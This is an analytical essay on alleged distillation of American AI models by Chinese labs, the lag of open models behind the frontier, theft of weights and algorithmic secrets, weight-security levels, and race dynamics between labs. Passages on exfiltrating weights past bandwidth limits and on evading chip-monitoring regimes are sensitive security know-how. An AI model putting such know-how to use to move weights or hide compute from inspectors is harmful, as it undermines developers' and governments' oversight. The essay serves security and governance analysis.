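In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). It later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to the radio station WDEZ. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each, far more than people would type by hand. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the responses as training data.

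### Dates that don't fit

Part of the advisory's case against DeepSeek doesn't fit the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Only two of the 12 models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were certainly available by then, and perhaps a third, depending on what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini". Claude 3.7, for example, came out a month after R1.

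Later versions explain some of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March and August 2025 and R1 in May, so those updates could have included data from Claude 3.7 or the early Gemini 2.5 models. But three of the listed models came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say the distillation ended. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have given the wrong end date or mixed in material from a later campaign. Neither mistake would clear DeepSeek, but the list is poor evidence about the original R1, the model that made the company famous.

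The list for Moonshot is also careless. It includes an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download, and it counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure does leave out a lot, including DeepSeek's earlier research, but buying a model's answers is cheap. At Anthropic's 2025 list price of $15 per million tokens for text written by its mid-sized models, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. Distillation saves money because the student's developer doesn't pay for the research that went into the teacher, and that saving is much harder to estimate.

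### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). Two days after the advisory appeared, Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the commerce ministry had not addressed any of its details, and that the companies were not publicly known to have done so either.

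DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The company's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contain text written by other AI systems. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told *Nature* that nobody could be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without such examples.

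In July 2026, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot's most direct reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, whom Shen (2026) quotes in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Xian pointed out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record.

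According to Raschka's figures, Fable 5 became public earlier, on about June 9, which gave Moonshot around five weeks. That is still far too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it is probably enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stage of training. Xian's argument therefore shows that K3 can't be mainly a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rebut the advisory's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data.

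### How much distillation contributes

No public evidence directly measures how much distillation contributes to the leading Chinese models. The advisory describes the scale of collection but not how much it helped, and the two can differ greatly. In the Stasi's files, a small share of very valuable items had by far the largest estimated effect.

Anthropic's February figures suggest that the amount of distillation doesn't determine how good a model is. Particle News reports about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax. If distillation were the main source of capability, MiniMax should be well ahead of DeepSeek. Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website tracking the gap between open and closed models, records its shortest lag, 2.2 months, for a DeepSeek model. This is a weak test, since DeepSeek may have used accounts that Anthropic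 didn't catch or relied more on other companies' models.

K3's size also suggests that Moonshot did a lot of original work. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's largest model (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot had to design it and train it on an enormous amount of text before other models' answers could help it much. Several researchers Shen cites objected that the White House had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

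The experiment with R1 shows that fewer than a million good examples can greatly improve a small model. Alibaba allegedly collected over 150 times as many exchanges in three months. Distillation is likely to help most with tasks such as writing software over many steps, where a company would otherwise have to create its own training problems and pay experts to check the results.

Distillation probably makes the later stages of training faster and cheaper for companies that can already build a strong model. The agencies have not published enough evidence to support their claim that it is the core of these companies' development. To test that claim, a company would have to train the same large model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. DeepSeek came closest to doing this, but it trained a small model on data from another of its own models.

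There is also little sign that distillation has displaced Chinese research, as copying may have done in Soviet computing. DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued to publish new methods, and their lag behind the leaders has not grown steadily.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten, depending partly on which models and tests the researchers choose. Before Kimi K3 came out, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with the three months it estimated in October 2025. The two lags overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they can differ because a model's weights sometimes come out weeks after the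 model itself.

Raschka, a machine learning researcher, compared each open-weight model with the first closed model that had scored at least as well on a common index. He counted the days from the closed model's public release to the day the open model's weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Weights public | A closed model reached this level in | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
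| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | September 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | June 2026 | 175 days |

By December 3, 2026, the lag for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon can legally buy better chips than Moonshot and is much closer to the leading laboratories, so neither advantage guarantees a short lag. Distillation might explain some of Moonshot's lead over Amazon, but so might better researchers or greater effort.

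Open models lag further behind on harder or less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found open models four to six months behind when the questions were public and eight to ten months behind when they were private. Companies can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and a distilled model is likely to be weaker on questions unlike those it was trained on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similarly long lag for hacking and related skills.

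The performance gap can look small even when the lag is several months. In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the difference easier to picture by using the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. It puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. If the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, then

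ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

so a closed model can complete tasks about 74 percent longer. That could mean the difference between seven hours of work and twelve.

Converting index points into months is less reliable. Epoch AI has found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of eight points in 2026 would equal nearly seven months, but Epoch measured a lag of four months. One likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. A new closed model can pass an open one by eight points on the day it is released, when the lag in months is still zero.

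### From Llama 2 to R1

In 2023 open models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis combined four tests, setting the best result on each in that period to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on the same measure, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts V3 nearly ten months behind, the widest gap it records.

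R1 arrived one month later and was only about four months behind on Raschka's index. These sources measure different things, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the lag seems to have fallen by several months in a few weeks. This drop explains why *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the time of R1, while the tracker finds the largest just before it.

The likely cause was a new method of training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was its first model trained this way. OpenAI kept the method secret, but o1 showed everyone that it worked, much as Hiroshima had shown Soviet physicists that a bomb could work. DeepSeek developed its own version within months and then published the method, so other followers didn't have to repeat the work. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at between two and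 three and a half months by mid-2026.

The leading laboratories also kept improving their models. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on users' feedback could give closed laboratories a lasting advantage. Rivals can't easily get that feedback from published papers or distilled answers.

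### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026, the model ranked third on a widely used independent index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Scaling01 calls K3 a noticeable jump over earlier Chinese models. The jump came with a large increase in size, so Moonshot may have achieved it mainly by using more computing power.

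Its successor, K3.1 Pro, passed the level Fable 5 had set in June. The first closed model to match K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index was Claude Fable 5.1, which had been public for 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights were released. A model trained only to copy Fable 5 would be unlikely to beat it overall, so Moonshot must have added something, possibly including answers from newer American models.

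The visible lag grows by one day every day until a new open model appears, then drops. If no other open model had beaten K3, the lag would have grown from 95 days in July to about 200 in early November, just before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. Mozilla similarly says that the gap "resets every release cycle". An article written on launch day will therefore make the followers look closer than one written a month earlier or later.

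These steps are small for discontinuities. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot covered four to five months of the leaders' progress in three to four months, gaining about one month. Even the fall in the lag around R1 was less than a year. Much of each step also comes from companies improving a model over months and releasing it in one day, so their internal progress is probably smoother than it looks from outside. Distillation also smooths progress because a company can collect answers continuously. Nobody has shown that a single theft caused any of the steps.

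### Models the public can't see

All these lags compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A better estimate would be

true lag = visible lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

If Anthropic had a model at K3.1 Pro's level for four months before releasing it, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for one month, the true gap would be about five months rather than the 64 days between releases. The real holding times are mostly secret, but the leaders have more reason to wait. They spend longer on safety tests and can use an unreleased model to speed up their research, while a follower gains customers and attention by releasing quickly. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the visible one, and it could grow without outsiders noticing.

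Withholding a model from release also prevents distillation, because rivals can't collect its answers. To learn from it, they would need the developer's weights, documents or staff.

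## What follows for the security of frontier AI

A rival that wants a model its developer hasn't released must take something from inside the company. How much the theft helps depends on the rival's own engineers and chips. The table ranks the main targets roughly by how much they require of the thief, from least to most. It includes outputs for comparison, though a rival can collect those from outside once a model is on sale.

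| Target | Skill the thief needs | Computing power the thief needs | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Engineers who can run a large model | Enough to run the model | A finished model within days |
| Outputs | A team that can already train a strong model | Enough for the later stages of training | Some of the model's abilities |
| Training data | A team that can train a model from the start | A full training run | A better next model |
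| Algorithmic secrets | The same, plus the judgement to adapt the methods | A full training run and the experiments before it | Better models for as long as the methods stay useful |
| Staff | Less, because recruits bring their own | As much as for algorithmic secrets | Judgement about what to try next |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress the difference between weights and algorithmic secrets. A thief with the weights can run and adapt the model without further research. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train one. Some of the most valuable methods are also very easy to pass on. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

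Training data may be a more valuable target for espionage than it looks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of the public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the computing power of a frontier model, so the ratio could be quite different at full scale.

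### A sudden step that may not last

The Soviet Union had the American bomb design in 1945 but lacked the plutonium for a bomb until 1949. Model weights are a finished product, so a thief can copy them onto as many computers as it has without first building a factory.

Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token the model reads, and running it takes two for each token it writes. Training on 30 trillion tokens therefore uses as much computing power as writing 90 trillion. A thief with a hundredth of the developer's computing power could use the stolen model to write up to 900 billion tokens in the time the developer took to train it.

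If a follower eight months behind steals the leader's best model, its lag falls to zero within days. If it can only run the model, the lag then grows by a day each day, because the leader keeps improving. After eight months, the follower's own models reach the level of the stolen one, and it is eight months behind again.

A follower that can use the stolen model for research keeps some of the gain. If its research went 50 percent faster, its own models would reach the stolen model's level in 5.3 months, when it would be 5.3 months behind the leader. It could also train on the stolen model's reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Still, an eight-month jump is far below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. It would be unusual mainly for its speed, since no thief in the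 historical cases got a working product from blueprints within days.

### Whether scale makes spying less useful

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) argues that spying will matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that developers will eventually produce transformative AI with existing methods just by making their models large enough. A company that leads because it owns more chips has no equivalent of the implosion design for a spy to steal. The essay allows for exceptions, such as ideas about how to process data or assemble the computing power.

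Figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite suggest that scale and algorithms both mattered. Between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The computing power that developers used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale,

algorithms' share of progress = ln 3 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 5) = 0.41

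so algorithms accounted for about two-fifths of the combined growth.

That share seems to have risen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If other leading companies are similar, the condition behind the 2021 claim doesn't hold, and algorithmic secrets are worth more to a spy than believers in scale would have expected.

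Computing power still limits what a thief can do with those secrets, so an AI program's absorptive capacity depends partly on its chips. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

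If algorithms improve threefold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress to make up the difference. If its methods are eight months behind the leader's, stealing every secret the leader has would give it only a third of that progress.

The 2021 claim is also about ideas, and it doesn't carry over to weights. If progress comes mainly from scale, spying still matters, and a frontier model's weights are especially worth stealing because they contain the result of a training run that the thief couldn't afford.

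### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers a developer could probably keep out. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
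|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the states with the strongest hackers |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are so large. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. If a data center limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying the model would take 32 days, but sending a kilobyte of text describing a new method would take a thousandth of a second. The limit protects the weights only if every copy stays inside the data center. *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this is becoming less common.

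By late 2026 the leading companies were about halfway up the scale. On December 4 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story as placing both companies at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes it as placing them below level 3. Either way, a capable state could probably steal their model weights. The information came from two people familiar with the matter, and the reviews aren't public.

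Work on level 5 has begun, at least as a written standard. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for data centers and aims to keep researchers productive under them. The US government has a review process for new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the process was supposed to be voluntary, that it reportedly exempted American open-weight models, and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The same week, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described secret safety measures and lawmakers' complaints that the strategy was "ad-hoc".

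Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five matching levels for algorithmic secrets in July 2026. The first two mostly extend ordinary business security. The third requires a company to classify its information formally and watch for disloyal insiders. The top two add intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

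That combination sensibly puts the strongest protection on the target that demands the least from a thief, and it leaves researchers mostly free to talk to each other. But if Kaplan is right about algorithms, it also leaves the source of most of the recent progress open to any competent spy.

### What secrecy hides from outsiders

Protecting methods also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, used internal training figures, scores for unreleased models and staff forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

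Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models could save rivals many experiments. But it also meant that Anthropic was deciding what the public could know about its own risks. METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers can at least tell how much of the basis for those findings they can't check.

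An earlier case shows how much a public report can soften the private version. Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. The company added that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models that July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

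Secrecy can also make steady progress look like a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that there had been one step, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. With the unreleased models included, the record shows lasting acceleration. If a company progressing at twice its old pace holds a model back for four months, outsiders see eight months of progress at the old pace all at once. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but he wanted Congress to demand the full version.

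Suspicion of staff can harm the leading program more than a spy would. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying. The deportation, meant to prevent a leak, gave China an expert with all his tacit knowledge, and he went on to build missile systems for the country.

Even accurate vetting would flag mostly innocent people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that less than 0.1 percent of Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviets. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees with access to secrets, and two of them are spies. If its vetting catches 90 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 100 loyal employees and probably both spies. If the company dismissed them all, its rivals could hire the loyal ones. According to the essay, companies that care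 about safety could lose the most this way, because less careful competitors wouldn't vet anyone.

### Whether a narrower lead is more dangerous

Some people who don't mind which company wins still oppose AI espionage because they worry that a close race would make developers neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a catastrophe.

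Much depends on enmity, which is how much a team hates to lose. At 0 it doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the follower is willing to cut its safety level to (1 − enmity) times the leader's. To stay in front, the leader can afford

safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

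where the lead is the extra safety work the leader could do and still draw level with the follower. The inputs below are invented, so only the direction of the changes means anything.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety level | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Theft halves the lead, and the leader knows | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Theft halves the lead, and the leader doesn't know | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3, and the follower wins | 70% |
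| The leader knows, and the theft raises enmity | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this model, espionage that narrows the lead makes a catastrophe more likely. If the leader doesn't notice, it keeps doing as much safety work as before, and the follower can win by doing less.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a more complex model in which a large lead can be more dangerous than a small one. A hostile follower that is far behind may see neglecting safety as its only chance to win. In a closer race it could win without taking such risks, so a theft that narrowed the lead might make the follower more careful. As in the first model, more enmity always increases the danger.

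The two models conflict less about the situation in 2026 than they seem to. Chinese companies' visible lag is a matter of months, which hardly makes them desperate, so the first model probably fits better. The second would become more relevant if the leaders pulled far ahead with AI models they kept to themselves and their rivals found out.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the enmity spying creates outweighs any benefit from a closer race. It suggests that the exposure of Alan Nunn May as a spy in 1946 may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons. Spying can also make the follower bolder. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If so, spying may have changed when the Korean War began, even if it sped up the Soviet bomb only slightly.

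A commenter on the essay objected that both models leave out sabotage, war and government bans, which a frightened rival might prefer to cutting its safety work. The commenter also pointed out that secrecy may not protect a safe lead, because a leader that knows nothing about its rivals can't be sure it is ahead and may cut its own safety work just in case.

### Four policies for a developer with a lead

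The case for protecting the lead is strongest for model weights. A government or criminal group that stole them would have a frontier model within days, and the developer couldn't take it back or enforce any limits on its use. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level, and warns that AI will make weaker attackers more dangerous too. But security can't stop a rival's own research. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that even ending covert distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". The safety argument for protecting the lead also assumes that the leader would use the time it gained to work on safety, but a company could just as easily use it to build a more powerful model.

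By contrast, Kokotajlo's team wants nearly all algorithms to be published. Outside researchers could then check companies' claims, less progress would be hidden, and companies would have less reason to race. The evidence from wartime patents and gene sequences somewhat supports the idea that openness speeds up research, but faster research may not be a benefit if safety work can't keep pace. Publication would also help the strongest rivals most, and nobody could reverse it. If a later agreement to limit AI collapsed, many laboratories might be near the frontier instead of the few there now.

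A compromise is to keep capabilities secret and share what matters for safety. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures two weeks later. Such figures reveal much less than a method would, because they show a company's progress without explaining how it was made.

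Safety research often improves capabilities too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models better at following their developers' intentions and much more useful. A rival that had obtained the method before publication would have had an advantage with every model it trained. A company that shares only safety findings must decide whether each finding counts as safety or capabilities, and it has a commercial reason to classify the valuable ones as capabilities.

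Rivals could also verify each other's behavior instead of trusting or spying. Under the plan from Kokotajlo's team, inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to make dangerous use of the published algorithms. This monitoring could reduce suspicion, and counting chips requires less access to secrets than reading a company's code. But the plan works only if dangerous models need a lot of computing power.

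The next day, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Kaplan's figures cast doubt on this. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, about 3,200 chips could train an equally capable model two years later. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and publishing the algorithms would give any hidden project those improvements.

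Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and that the strongest ones probably took more operations. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ and that the newest methods would cut this to about 10²⁶. Monitoring could then still, for a while, catch attempts to build the most capable models. Another commenter thought that hidden projects now looked easier than the plan had assumed, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.
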